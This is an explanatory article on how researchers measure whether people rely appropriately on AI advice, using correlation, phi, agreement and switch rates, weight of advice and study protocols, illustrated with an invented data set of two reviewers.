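# Measuring whether people rely on AI appropriately: correlation, switch rates, per-decision accuracy and signal detection

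## Accepting and overriding AI advice: the basic concepts and a worked data set

Appropriate reliance on artificial intelligence (AI) means following an AI system's advice when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. The issue arises whenever a person makes a decision with an AI recommendation in hand, such as a radiologist reading a mammogram with a suggested rating next to the image, or a programmer reviewing generated code before adding it to a product. Both make the final decision and are responsible for the result. Researchers have devised many measures of how well people decide when to follow AI advice. Most of these measures are averages, which can look good even if a person follows the AI into the few mistakes that do serious harm.

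A person accepts the AI's advice when their final decision agrees with it, and overrides it when their decision goes against it. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2023) starts from the four outcomes that are possible when a question has only two answers. The decision is correct if the person accepts right advice or overrides wrong advice, and mistaken if they accept wrong advice or override right advice. The usual argument for keeping a person in charge, that people will catch the AI's failures, holds only to the extent that they can tell wrong advice from right.

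Accepting advice does not by itself show that the advice changed anything, since a doctor may have already settled on the same diagnosis. Many experiments therefore ask people for their own answer, the first judgement, before showing them the advice, and then let them keep or change it. Psychologists who study human advisers have long used this method. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, give two reasons for using it with AI. Without a first judgement, researchers cannot tell whether someone accepted the advice after weighing it or simply held the same opinion already. It also matters morally whether wrong advice led a competent person away from a correct answer or whether that person would have been wrong anyway.

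Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experimental studies in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*. Twenty recorded participants' first judgement, before they saw the AI's advice, and four showed the advice from the start (some studies used both designs). Schoeffer and colleagues point out that in many real decisions nobody forms an independent answer before the AI is involved, and that people who have committed to an answer may cling to it. The first judgement is very informative, but an organisation usually has to make a special effort to collect it.

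Hospitals have reason to measure whether clinicians rely on AI appropriately. In a study by Dratsch and colleagues, reported in *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026), 27 radiologists read mammograms with AI suggestions that were deliberately wrong in 12 of 40 cases. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of cases correctly when the suggestion was right and only 19.8% when it was wrong. The most experienced group's accuracy fell less, from 82.3% to 45.5%. Software teams worry about programmers accepting generated code that contains a security flaw, an example that *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) uses to explain overreliance. Regulators often count on human review as a legal safeguard. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions handle personal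 data, argued in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that when an operator accepts an output mainly because a machine produced it, the decision is in effect automated.

### Trust and reliance

Lee and See's *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review in *Human Factors*, distinguishes trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is a behaviour. Most later authors follow this distinction, though everyday speech and a good deal of research have treated the two as the same. Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Reliance is what the person then does, which with AI advice means accepting or overriding it.

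In Lee and See's account, several steps connect trust to reliance: beliefs about a system shape trust, trust shapes the intention to use the system, and the intention becomes action only if circumstances allow. An operator may trust the automation but have no time to engage it, or may find that engaging it takes more effort than it saves. People may also rely on advice without trusting its source. Schemmer and colleagues give the example of a customer who does not trust the bank's adviser but decides, after some thought, that following the advice is still the best option. Students interviewed for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) were scornful of AI's competence but relied on it heavily. One explained, "If I am stuck at 2 AM, AI is my only option".

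In the experiment behind *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants' scores on a trust questionnaire were only loosely related to how often they followed the AI's recommendation. The correlation was 0.425, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Squaring it shows that the scores account for about 18% of the differences in behaviour. Even this correlation may be higher than usual. Patton and Wickens (2024), in *The relationship of trust and dependence*, reviewed the literature on automation and found that the average correlation across people was quite low. They also found that raising the reliability of the automation raised trust ratings twice as fast as it raised actual dependence.

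A questionnaire can help explain why people rely on a system, but it is a poor substitute for observing how they use its advice. If a hospital's radiologists all say they have a healthy scepticism of AI, the hospital has still learnt little about what they will do with the next wrong suggestion.

### Over-reliance, under-reliance and appropriate reliance

Over-reliance means accepting wrong advice, and under-reliance means overriding correct advice. Older research on automation uses the related terms misuse and disuse, which Lee and See illustrate with real cases. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of their potential benefit.

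Automation bias, a related term, is people's tendency to rely too heavily on automated outputs and discount information that contradicts them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites evidence of this tendency in AI-assisted decisions, including medical diagnosis, and adds that its strength seems to vary with the task, the interface and who is accountable.

Researchers disagree about how to classify cases in which a person's first judgement is wrong, the AI's advice is wrong in the same way, and the person keeps the original answer. Raees and Papangelis set out the eight possible combinations of first judgement, advice and final decision, and show that the older tradition counts this one as over-reliance because the person ends up accepting wrong advice. Schemmer and colleagues exclude it because the AI only confirmed what the person already thought, so there is no way to tell whether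 the person relied on the advice or on their own judgement. The older, broader count does not require the person's first judgement, so an organisation can calculate it from ordinary records once it knows the correct answers. Schemmer and colleagues' narrower count isolates the cases in which wrong advice displaced a correct answer.

Appropriate reliance on a single decision can be defined as accepting the AI's advice if it is right and overriding it if it is wrong. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) object in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* that this standard conflates a mistaken belief about how often the AI is right with a failure to use the information in the case at hand. Nobody meets the standard perfectly, because some AI errors are impossible for a person to notice.

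Other authors therefore define appropriate reliance by overall results. Schemmer and colleagues describe a view from automation research that always relying on a machine is appropriate if it is right 99% of the time and the person only 50%. They propose a more demanding definition, in which reliance is appropriate when the person with AI advice outperforms both the person alone and the AI alone. Raees and Papangelis are wary of treating high accuracy as enough, since a person who accepts everything from an accurate system is merely complying with it.

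The two ways of thinking can lead to opposite conclusions about the same person. Someone who accepts every output of the 99% machine acts sensibly on average but over-relies every time the machine fails. If all mistakes are about equally serious, this difference is mostly a matter of terminology. It matters in practice when a few failures are much worse than the rest.

### Two reviewers and a thousand cases

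In an invented data set, two reviewers, A and B, each judge the same 1,000 yes-or-no cases. They record a first judgement, see the AI's advice, and then give a final answer. The AI is right in 950 cases and wrong in 50. Forty of its errors are ordinary. The other ten are high-stakes failures, in which the AI labels a dangerous case "safe" and accepting its advice does far more harm than accepting an ordinary error.

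A and B make identical first judgements, and neither ever changes an answer that the AI confirms. When they were wrong at first and the AI is right, each switches to the AI's answer in 171 of 190 cases. They differ only when they were right at first and the AI is wrong.

| | AI right | Ordinary AI errors | High-stakes AI failures | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of cases | 950 | 40 | 10 | 1,000 |
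| First judgement right (A and B alike) | 760 | 30 | 8 | 798 |
| First judgement differs from the AI's advice | 190 | 30 | 8 | 228 |
| A switches to the AI's answer | 171 | 6 | 8 | 185 |
| B switches to the AI's answer | 171 | 14 | 0 | 185 |
| A's final answer right | 931 | 24 | 0 | 955 |
| B's final answer right | 931 | 16 | 8 | 955 |

The bottom rows follow from the ones above. When the AI is right, each reviewer starts with 760 correct answers and gains 171 by switching, for a total of 931. When the AI is wrong, a reviewer finishes with the correct answer only by starting with it and keeping it. There are only two possible answers, so a wrong first judgement matches the AI's and stays wrong. A keeps 24 of 30 correct first judgements on the ordinary errors and none of 8 on the high-stakes failures, while B keeps 16 of 30 and all 8. Both therefore end with 24 correct answers on the AI's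 50 mistakes, and 931 + 24 = 955 correct answers in all.

Reviewers A and B both reach a final accuracy of 95.5%. Each would have scored 79.8% on their first, unaided judgements, and the AI alone scores 95.0%. Each reviewer overrides 24 pieces of wrong advice and 19 pieces of right advice, a net gain of five correct decisions over the AI alone. By Schemmer and colleagues' definition, both reviewers rely on the AI appropriately, because their final accuracy is higher than both their unaided accuracy and the AI's.

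These numbers are made up but plausible. AI systems with error rates this low or lower are already in clinical trials. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a pathology trial in which the displayed prediction was wrong in 120 of 5,264 assisted readings, or 2.3%. The reviewers in the made-up data overrode 24 of 50 wrong pieces of advice, or 48%, which is, if anything, a little high. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), participants overrode wrong advice in 40.0% of cases when the AI gave no explanation and in 37.7% when it did.

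The narrow lead over the AI alone is also realistic, perhaps even generous. *AI Consilium* (2026) discusses a 2026 randomised trial in which clinicians did better with AI than with conventional resources but showed no clear advantage over the AI alone.

The closest real counterpart to A and B comes from dermatology. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) asked 46 physicians to answer questions unaided, then showed them an AI system's answer and its cited sources and let them revise. Over 736 decisions, accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. After seeing the AI's answers, the physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 correct answers to wrong ones, a net gain of 87.

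Chanda and colleagues looked at the decisions in which a physician had been right and the AI was wrong. The physicians kept their correct answer in 31 of 48 cases (65%), and A and B keep theirs in 24 of 38 (63%). When the physicians judged that none of the cited sources supported the AI's wrong answer, they kept their own in 23 of 25 cases. When they thought that at least one source did support it, they kept their own in only 8 of 23.

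That study used the physicians' own ratings to divide the cases by how well supported the wrong answer looked, not by how dangerous it was. Its numbers are also small, so it does not show that doctors are especially likely to accept the most dangerous errors. It does show that doctors can resist one kind of wrong advice well and another kind poorly while their overall rate still looks respectable. Reviewer A is an extreme example of this pattern, and the errors A resists poorly happen to be the ones that matter most.

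Unaided, A would have passed two of the ten dangerous cases as safe. With the AI's advice, A passes all ten, even though A's overall accuracy rises by 15.7 percentage points. B sees the same advice and still passes only two. However, B makes 24 mistakes on the AI's ordinary errors, compared with A's 16, and these eight extra mistakes exactly offset the eight dangerous cases that B catches and A misses.

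Reviewers A and B have identical totals. Each accepts the AI's advice 957 times and overrides it 43 times, switches 185 times, accepts 26 pieces of wrong advice and rejects 19 pieces of right advice. A supervisor who looked only at these totals would have no reason to prefer one reviewer to the other. Which measures can distinguish A from B, and what would an organisation have to record to compute them?

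## Correlation between reliance and the AI's accuracy

People who rely on AI appropriately should rely on it more when it is more accurate. One way to check this is to compute a correlation coefficient, a number between −1 and 1 that shows how closely two quantities rise and fall together. A person who paid no attention to the AI's quality would have a correlation near zero, but a person with a high correlation can still over-rely on the AI a great deal. Reviewers A and B have exactly the same correlation.

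### What researchers correlate

In many experiments, researchers correlate trust with reliability, meaning the share of the AI's advice that is right. Participants work through blocks of cases with an automated aid whose reliability the experimenter changes from block to block, and they rate their trust in it as they go. Other experiments compare people's ratings of several systems of different quality. In both designs, the researcher needs the questionnaire ratings and the AI's true reliability for each rating.

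An organisation without questionnaire data can instead correlate how often people accepted a system's advice with how often that advice was right. Each data point is a system, or a person who has worked with a particular system. The most detailed version uses individual cases, correlating whether a person accepted each piece of advice with whether it was right. This requires the correct answer for every case but not the person's first judgement.

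All of these measures require independent evidence of how well the AI performs. *Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems* (2026) had no such evidence, so it used people's own opinions of whether their trust matched the system's quality. That is a weak substitute, because people who trust a system too much usually believe they trust it the right amount.

Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller (2023), in *Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems*, surveyed 96 papers on matching people's trust to what a system can do. Researchers most often tested whether people gave a reliable system higher average ratings than an unreliable one. Wischnewski and colleagues object that this is only a relative measure, since people may trust the unreliable system less and still trust it far too much. They cite eleven papers that used correlations, which they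 consider an improvement, but the same objection applies to correlations.

### Calibration, resolution and specificity

Lee and See distinguish three aspects of how well trust fits a system, two of which are calibration and resolution. Calibration is the match between how much a person trusts the system and how capable it is. Trust that exceeds the system's capability is overtrust, and trust that falls short of it is distrust. Resolution is how finely a person's trust separates levels of capability. If a system improves from poor to excellent and a person's trust hardly changes, resolution is low.

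Specificity is how closely trust is tied to a particular part of the system or a particular moment. A doctor whose trust has high functional specificity might trust an AI to find fractures but not tumours. If the doctor's trust also has high temporal specificity, it will fall when a faulty scanner starts producing poor images and recover after the repair.

Lee and See illustrate calibration with a graph that has capability on the horizontal axis and trust on the vertical. Perfect calibration is the diagonal, with overtrust above it and distrust below. A correlation measures how closely the points follow a rising straight line, which can be well above the diagonal or much flatter, so it does not measure calibration. It measures resolution only in part, because a high correlation requires trust to rise consistently with capability, but not by much. Whether it reflects specificity depends on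 what the researcher correlates. A correlation across blocks of time reflects temporal specificity, for example, while one across whole systems cannot show whether people know which functions of each system are weak.

### Why correlation ignores the level of reliance

Suppose that an organisation uses five AI systems and records how often its staff accept the advice of each.

| System | Accuracy | Acceptance rate | Difference |
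|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 80% | 20 points |
| 2 | 70% | 85% | 15 points |
| 3 | 80% | 90% | 10 points |
| 4 | 90% | 95% | 5 points |
| 5 | 98% | 99% | 1 point |

The correlation between accuracy and acceptance is exactly 1. The usual coefficient, Pearson's r, is

r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √(Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(y − ȳ)²)

where x is a system's accuracy, y is its acceptance rate, x̄ and ȳ are the averages over the five systems (79.6% and 89.8%), and Σ means adding up over all five. Subtracting the averages removes the overall level of acceptance from the calculation, and the division removes the size of the swings. In this example the acceptance rate is always 50 points plus half the accuracy. All five points therefore lie on one straight line, which is all that a correlation of 1 requires.

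Staff nonetheless accept the worst system's advice 20 percentage points too often. In every 100 cases it is right 60 times and they accept its advice 80 times, so they must accept at least 20 of its 40 errors. If they accepted every system's advice 20 points less often, the correlation would still be 1, although they would be overriding a lot of correct advice from the best system. If they accepted everything from all five systems, which is the most extreme over-reliance possible, the correlation would be undefined rather than low, because the formula would divide by zero.

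Subtracting accuracy from the acceptance rate immediately shows the problem with the worst system, though that comparison has its own faults. In some experiments, researchers also calculate how much reliance would be ideal. Wischnewski and colleagues describe one by Jensen and colleagues, in which participants looked for dangerous vehicles in a set of images and could either check an image themselves or leave it to an automated aid. Participants earned credit for both speed and accuracy, so the researchers could calculate how many images a participant should leave to an aid of a given reliability, and count anything above that number as overtrust.

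### The phi coefficient and the two reviewers

The case-by-case correlation is called the phi coefficient (φ). It uses four counts, which are the same for reviewers A and B.

| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | a = 931 | b = 26 |
| Overridden | c = 19 | d = 24 |

φ = (ad − bc) / √((a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d))

Phi is Pearson's r for two yes-or-no quantities. It equals 1 if a person accepts all the right advice and overrides all the wrong advice, and 0 if they accept right and wrong advice at the same rate. For both A and B, the numerator is 931 × 24 − 26 × 19 = 21,850 and the denominator is √(957 × 43 × 950 × 50), or about 44,212, so phi is 0.49.

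Phi gives each of the ten high-stakes failures the same weight as each of the forty ordinary errors. If A caught eight of the ten high-stakes failures and changed nothing else, phi would rise from 0.49 to 0.61. But A could reach 0.62 while still missing all ten, by cutting needless overrides from 19 to 5. A more cautious reviewer who overrode all 50 pieces of wrong advice, along with 150 pieces of right advice, would have a phi of only 0.46, lower than A's, despite letting no dangerous case through. Whether catching every error justifies 150 needless overrides depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does, which phi does not measure.

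Computing phi separately for each kind of error does distinguish the two reviewers. Using the 950 pieces of right advice and only the high-stakes failures, phi is −0.01 for A and 0.48 for B. Using the right advice and only the ordinary errors, it is 0.56 for A and 0.41 for B. But this requires the organisation to label the AI's errors by severity. With those labels, it could instead count how many of the ten high-stakes failures each reviewer caught.

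Phi also changes with how often the AI fails, even if the person's behaviour does not. It can be rewritten as

φ = (share of right advice accepted − share of wrong advice accepted) × √(p(1 − p) / q(1 − q))

where p is the AI's accuracy and q is the overall acceptance rate. A and B accept 98% of right advice and 52% of wrong advice. The table shows what phi would be if they kept those two rates while working with other AI systems.

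| Share of advice that is wrong | Phi |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.53 |
| 5% (the invented data) | 0.49 |
| 1% | 0.30 |
| 0.1% | 0.10 |

The reviewers in every row are equally good at telling right advice from wrong. Phi falls because needless overrides come to outnumber the AI's errors. When the AI is wrong once in 1,000 cases, a reviewer who overrides 2% of right advice makes about 20 needless overrides for every AI error. A low phi with a very accurate AI therefore doesn't prove that the reviewer was careless, and comparing two people's phi is misleading if their AI systems fail at different rates.

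### Group averages and individual judgement

A strong correlation between group averages does not show that anyone in those groups can tell right advice from wrong. Suppose each of the five systems in the earlier example has its own team of users. Each team has heard roughly how good its system is and accepts the percentage of advice shown in the table, but picks at random which advice to accept. The correlation across teams is still 1, but the expected phi within each team is zero. The team with the best system accepts 99% of that system's errors.

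Reliance can correlate with an AI's accuracy just because people know how accurate the system is on average. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) points out that this knowledge gives users broad guidance but does not help them judge an individual prediction. To judge one, they need information about the case, such as the AI's confidence in its answer.

An experiment's design can also hide what individuals do. In 49 of the 96 papers that Wischnewski and colleagues surveyed, each participant experienced only one version of whatever the experimenters varied. If one group works with a 60% reliable aid and another with a 90% reliable aid, the second group may report more trust. But because nobody used both aids, the result cannot show that any one person would notice the difference.

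Even when everyone experiences every level of reliability, averages can mislead. Suppose an aid's reliability falls by 20 percentage points, and half the participants lower their trust by 40 points while the other half do not lower it. Average trust falls by 20 points, which matches the change in reliability even though no individual participant's trust does.

### Does trust that tracks reliability help people catch errors?

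*Are Well-calibrated Users Effective Users?* (Merritt, Lee and colleagues, 2015) tested whether people with better-calibrated trust also perform better. Participants screened X-ray images with the help of an automated aid. In successive blocks, the aid's reliability rose from 80% to 95% in five-point steps for some participants and fell from 95% to 80% for others. The researchers measured calibration in three ways: how accurately participants perceived the aid's reliability, how much that perception shifted as the reliability changed, and how much their trust shifted. None of these measures was strongly associated with task performance or with spotting the aid's errors.

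Merritt and colleagues recognised that large shifts in trust may be overreactions, which lead to poor decisions about when to use the aid. A simpler possible explanation is that someone who knows the aid is right 80% of the time still has to work out which answers are wrong. Noticing that the aid has got worse since the last block is a different skill from noticing that it has missed a weapon in a particular bag.

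Lee and See describe a similar result from a 1993 experiment by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman, which used a questionnaire to measure people's general tendency to be complacent about automation. When the automation's reliability was constant, people with high complacency scores, who were more inclined to trust automation, detected 53.4% of its failures, while those with low scores detected only 18.7%. Lee and See suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to what the automation can do.

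*Individual Differences in the Calibration of Trust in Automation* (2014) supports that suggestion. In its experiment, 225 participants searched 200 X-ray images of luggage for weapons with the help of an automated aid. The aid's reliability fell from 100% to 80% for one group, rose from 60% to 80% for another and stayed at 80% for a third. Participants who expected automation to be trustworthy were more sensitive to both rises and falls in reliability. This difference disappeared when the experimenters changed what participants believed caused the aid's errors. The experimenters concluded that people learn more about when an aid is unreliable if they attribute its errors to something outside the aid, such as the situation it is working in.

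These participants differed in their ratings of trust and of the aid's reliability. Given what Merritt and colleagues found, those differences are weak evidence that the more sensitive participants would also catch more of the weapons the aid missed.

The correlation can also depend on how easily people can see the AI's errors. In *Calibrating Trust Toward an Autonomous Image Classifier* (Ingram, Moreton and colleagues, 2021), 74 people accepted or rejected the labels that an AI system gave to 160 images, half of them cropped and blurred. Participants' trust depended mainly on how well the system performed, but image quality and differences between participants also influenced it. Most participants preferred versions that displayed the system's confidence, yet those displays did not improve their trust. People can easily see that a label is wrong when the picture is clear, so a strong correlation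 in such a task may reflect how obvious the errors are as much as how carefully people judge the advice.

*The Influence of Exposure and Error Type on Estimates of Automation Reliability* (2026), published in *Human Factors*, varied how much experience people had with an automated aid and how noticeable its errors were, then assessed their estimates of its reliability. It treats the sensitivity and calibration of those estimates as separate outcomes, which a single correlation cannot distinguish. (Sensitivity here concerns estimates of a system's overall reliability. In signal detection theory, it means telling individual pieces of wrong advice from right advice.) Separating sensitivity from calibration matters for reviewer A because an AI that calls a dangerous case "safe" may give no visible sign of failure for months, so A would have little reason to lower either their estimates of its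 reliability or their trust in it.

Researchers can also measure trust, reliance and capability in comparable units to see how far apart they are. *Quantifying Calibration* (Goroza, McCarthy-Bui and colleagues, 2025) describes a computer game designed to do this, in which a player and a robot called Otto sort puzzle pieces on a conveyor belt. In a practice round without Otto, the game adjusts how often new pieces appear until the player sorts 80% of them. In later rounds, Otto can sort 20%, 50% or 80% of the pieces in time, and the player decides how much of the work to give it, from none to all. The game pauses every 20 pieces for the player to report how much they trust Otto. The researchers planned to recruit about 100 people.

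All three quantities are on ratio scales, which have a true zero, so they can be meaningfully divided as well as subtracted. If a player gives 80% of the work to an Otto that can handle 50%, subtraction shows the 30-point gap, which a correlation would not show. However, Otto only fails by not reaching some pieces in time and never sorts one incorrectly, so the game can show whether people delegate too much but not whether they catch wrong answers.

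### Where correlation is useful

A correlation is a good test of whether people respond at all to changes in an AI's quality. If an update makes a diagnostic AI much worse and clinicians keep accepting its advice as often as before, something is wrong, whatever the right acceptance rate is. *Supporting detection of hostile intentions* (2023) cites studies in which people's trust in an automated aid, or their dependence on it, did not change when its accuracy did.

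Such a change can be hard to notice. *Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids* (2026) analyses an experiment in which 60 people used an aid that began at 75% or 90% reliability and then lost 0, 5 or 10 percentage points without warning. It examines whether participants had reported a decline after 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 trials. If an aid drops from 90% to 85%, people will see about 15 errors in 100 cases instead of 10, and chance alone can easily produce a difference that large. The condition with no loss is needed to show how often people report a decline that has not occurred.

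Correlation can also help an organisation compare several AI systems, using only each system's accuracy and acceptance rate. If staff accept one system's advice more often than that of a more accurate system, the organisation should find out why. But it should interpret the coefficient cautiously when there are few systems. With five, a correlation has to exceed about 0.88 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

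The value of calibration is better supported for people's beliefs about themselves. In *The ABC's of Who Benefits from Working with AI*, Caplin, Deming and colleagues (2024) asked 732 people to estimate the probability that the person in each of 160 photographs was over 21. Some participants also saw an AI's estimate for half of the photographs. They knew that the AI was more accurate than the average person but less accurate than the best.

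Caplin and colleagues measured calibration from the answers that participants gave without AI, as

calibration = −|average confidence − share of answers correct|

The best possible score is zero, which a person gets if, for example, they are 75% confident on average and right 75% of the time. Among people of equal ability, a one-standard-deviation improvement in calibration raised the benefit of AI assistance by 20%. People who had low ability and knew it gained the most. Caplin and colleagues also estimate that if everyone were well calibrated, AI would narrow the performance gap between participants by nearly twice as much as it already does.

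This supports the idea that accurate beliefs help people use AI, though the beliefs here are about their own skill, not the AI's. It also favours measuring the gap between belief and reality over measuring a correlation, since a person who was 20 points overconfident on every photograph would score badly here. But the measure is still an average, so someone who was 20 points overconfident on half the photographs and 20 points underconfident on the other half would appear perfectly calibrated. Caplin and colleagues' results held under alternative definitions of the measure, including one that compares confidence with accuracy separately at different levels of confidence.

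## Agreement rates and switch rates

An organisation can calculate agreement and switch rates without knowing which of the AI's answers were right, unlike the correlation between acceptance and accuracy. The agreement rate, or acceptance rate, is the share of all final decisions that match the AI's advice. The switch rate is how often people abandon their first judgement and adopt the AI's advice. For numerical answers such as forecasts, researchers use the weight of advice, which is how far people move towards the AI's number.

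None of these measures requires the correct answers, so they are easy to use, but they cannot show whether someone was right to agree. They are still common. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, eight report an agreement rate and eight report a switch rate.

### Counting agreements and switches

He, Buijsman and Gadiraju (2023), in *How Stated Accuracy of an AI System and Analogies to Explain Accuracy*, calculate the two rates as

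agreement rate = final decisions that match the AI's advice / all decisions

switch rate = switches to the AI's answer / first judgements that differed from the AI's advice

Other researchers divide the switches by all decisions instead, which gives a very different number for the same behaviour.

| Measure | What an organisation must record | Reviewers A and B |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement rate | Advice, final decision | 957 of 1,000 (95.7%) |
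| Switch rate, all cases | First judgement, advice, final decision | 185 of 1,000 (18.5%) |
| Switch rate, disagreements only | First judgement, advice, final decision | 185 of 228 (81.1%) |

In 772 of the 1,000 cases, the reviewers' first judgement matched the AI's advice before they saw it, which accounts for most of their agreement with the AI. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out that one cannot infer reliance from such cases. A third reviewer whose first judgements matched the advice 957 times and who never changed an answer would have the same agreement rate as A and B, even though the AI influenced none of that reviewer's decisions.

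Real experiments have the same problem. In one by Yin and colleagues, described by He and colleagues, people predicted whether someone would want to see their date again. When participants did not know how accurate the AI was, about 75% of their final decisions agreed with it, but they switched to its answer in only 30% of the cases where they first disagreed. If nobody abandoned an answer that the AI confirmed, about 64% of first judgements must have matched the AI's. Switching then accounts for only about 11 of the 75 percentage points.

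Researchers can estimate switch rates without recording people's first judgements if a separate group works without the AI. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) used this method on an existing data set. If 40% of the unaided group disagree with the AI on a case but only 10% of the advised group do, the advice has removed three quarters of the disagreement, so the estimated switch rate is 75%. The estimate describes groups rather than individuals. The method also assigns a rate of zero to cases where the whole unaided group agreed with the AI. Nobody could have switched in those cases, so including them in the average makes switching look rarer than it was.

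### Weight of advice

For a numerical answer,

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

Suppose a hospital manager expects 100 admissions next week, the AI forecasts 140, and the manager settles on 130. The manager has moved 30 of the 40 admissions between the two forecasts, so the weight of advice is 0.75. It would be 0 if the manager had ignored the advice and 1 if the manager had adopted it fully. On a yes-or-no question the weight can only be 0 or 1, so its average over all disagreements is the switch rate, which is 0.81 for A and B.

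The manager's weight is 0.75 regardless of how many patients arrive next week. If 140 arrive, the manager should have moved further toward the advice. If 100 arrive, the manager's original forecast was exactly right, and following the advice made it worse.

The ratio is also unstable when the advice is close to the first answer. If the AI had forecast 102 admissions and the manager had settled on 106, the weight would be 3. The weight is negative if people move away from the advice, and undefined if the advice equals their first answer. In a forecasting experiment, *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) therefore left out cases in which the gap between the advice and the first answer was below five units, and set remaining ratios below 0 to 0 and those above 1 to 1. The average weight was 0.41 for advice from a personal AI and 0.44 for advice from a human expert. Fitting a single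 weight to all the forecasts together, which gave large gaps more influence, produced 0.55 for both. Weights from different papers are therefore hard to compare. An average can also hide how people behave, since a weight of 0.5 may mean that everyone moved halfway towards the advice or that half the participants adopted it and half ignored it.

### Should the acceptance rate match the AI's accuracy?

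Researchers often interpret an acceptance rate by comparing it with the AI's accuracy. By this matching rule, people over-rely on an AI that is right 95% of the time if they accept more than 95% of its advice, and under-rely on it if they accept less. Schoeffer and colleagues use the terms this way, and He and colleagues apply the same reasoning when they call accepting 80% of a 95% accurate system's advice too little. Figliè, Caputo and colleagues (2026), in *Neither Replacement nor Panacea*, list the rule as one of several tests for excessive reliance and note that researchers have not agreed on any acceptance rate as the norm.

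Reviewers A and B pass almost perfectly, with an acceptance rate of 95.7% for an AI that is 95.0% accurate. Some algebra shows why this says so little about them:

acceptance rate − AI accuracy = (wrong advice accepted − right advice overridden) / all cases

For A and B the difference is (26 − 19) / 1,000, or 0.7 percentage points. The rule depends only on whether the two kinds of mistake are equally common, so someone who made 50 of each would match the AI's accuracy while accepting all of its errors.

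Schoeffer and colleagues calculate how much final accuracy can vary under the rule. If an AI is 70% accurate and a person accepts 70% of its advice, the person's final accuracy can be anywhere from 40% to 100%, depending on which advice they accept. The range is narrower when the AI is more accurate, but at A and B's acceptance rate, final accuracy could still be anywhere from 90.7% to 99.3%.

In one condition of *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, participants worked with an AI that was 75% accurate. They followed 77.4% of its right advice and overrode 35.4% of its wrong advice, so they accepted about 74% of its advice overall. By the matching rule, their reliance was nearly ideal, even though they accepted almost two thirds of the AI's errors. Their final accuracy was about 67%, lower than the 75% they would have reached by accepting everything.

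The rule is also wrong in principle, because it tells people to override advice even if they have no idea which advice is wrong. For someone who cannot tell right advice from wrong, Schoeffer and colleagues give the expected accuracy as

final accuracy = q × p + (1 − q) × (1 − p)

where p is the AI's accuracy and q is the share of its advice that the person accepts. If p is 70%, a person who follows the rule and accepts 70% of the advice can expect to be right 58% of the time. Accepting everything would raise that to 70%. If p is 95%, following the rule gives 90.5% and accepting everything gives 95%. As long as the AI is right more than half the time, every random override lowers expected accuracy. When people can tell neither when the AI is wrong nor when they themselves are, they do best by always following whichever of the two is more accurate overall.

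The same problem arises for people who can spot some errors. Suppose a reviewer recognises ten of the AI's 50 errors, overrides those and accepts everything else. The acceptance rate is 99%, which counts as over-reliance under the rule, and the final accuracy is 96%. To lower the acceptance rate to 95%, the reviewer would have to override another 40 cases at random. The AI would be right in about 38 of those, so accuracy would fall to about 92%.

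The discussion so far concerns accuracy, which counts every mistake equally. A reviewer who always followed the AI would be 95% accurate on the invented data but would pass all ten dangerous cases as safe. Always following the AI may be the most accurate policy for someone who cannot recognise its errors, but such a reviewer adds nothing to the AI's decisions.

A large gap between acceptance and accuracy does show that some reliance is misplaced. A person who accepts only 80% of a 95% accurate system's advice must be rejecting correct advice in at least 15% of decisions, and so can get at most 85% of them right. A study by He and colleagues tested whether people under-rely because they do not understand what a stated accuracy means. The researchers gave 281 people a loan-approval task with an AI, and told some of them that it was 75% accurate, or that it was about as accurate as a five-day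 weather forecast. Neither description helped participants rely on the AI appropriately. The researchers suspect that people overestimated their own skill. In a pilot study, 20 people without advice got only 43% of the same loan decisions right.

### First judgement first, or advice from the start

To calculate a person's switch rate, researchers need the judgement that person made before seeing the AI's advice. Studies that collect this first judgement use a sequential protocol, also called a judge-advisor system. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) used this protocol and also had participants rate their confidence in both answers. To check that participants had read the AI's explanation, it asked them to select the features the explanation highlighted. In a concurrent protocol, people see the advice from the start, so researchers can measure agreement but not switching.

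The protocol also changes how people behave. People tend to stay close to whichever answer comes first (anchoring), which is the AI's in a concurrent protocol and their own in a sequential one. Answering first may also make them examine the case more carefully. According to research summarised in *From Evidence to Decision* (2024), people who see the advice first decide faster and feel more confident but are more likely to over-rely on it. Experts who answer first tend to underuse the advice, even when the AI is more accurate than they are.

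*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) compared the two protocols with 19 veterinary radiologists. Each examined 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings, with an AI tool that flagged the findings it rated as at least 60% likely. Eleven radiologists saw the flags immediately, and eight saw them only after recording a diagnosis. Final diagnoses matched the AI's on 91% of findings in the first group and 89% in the second.

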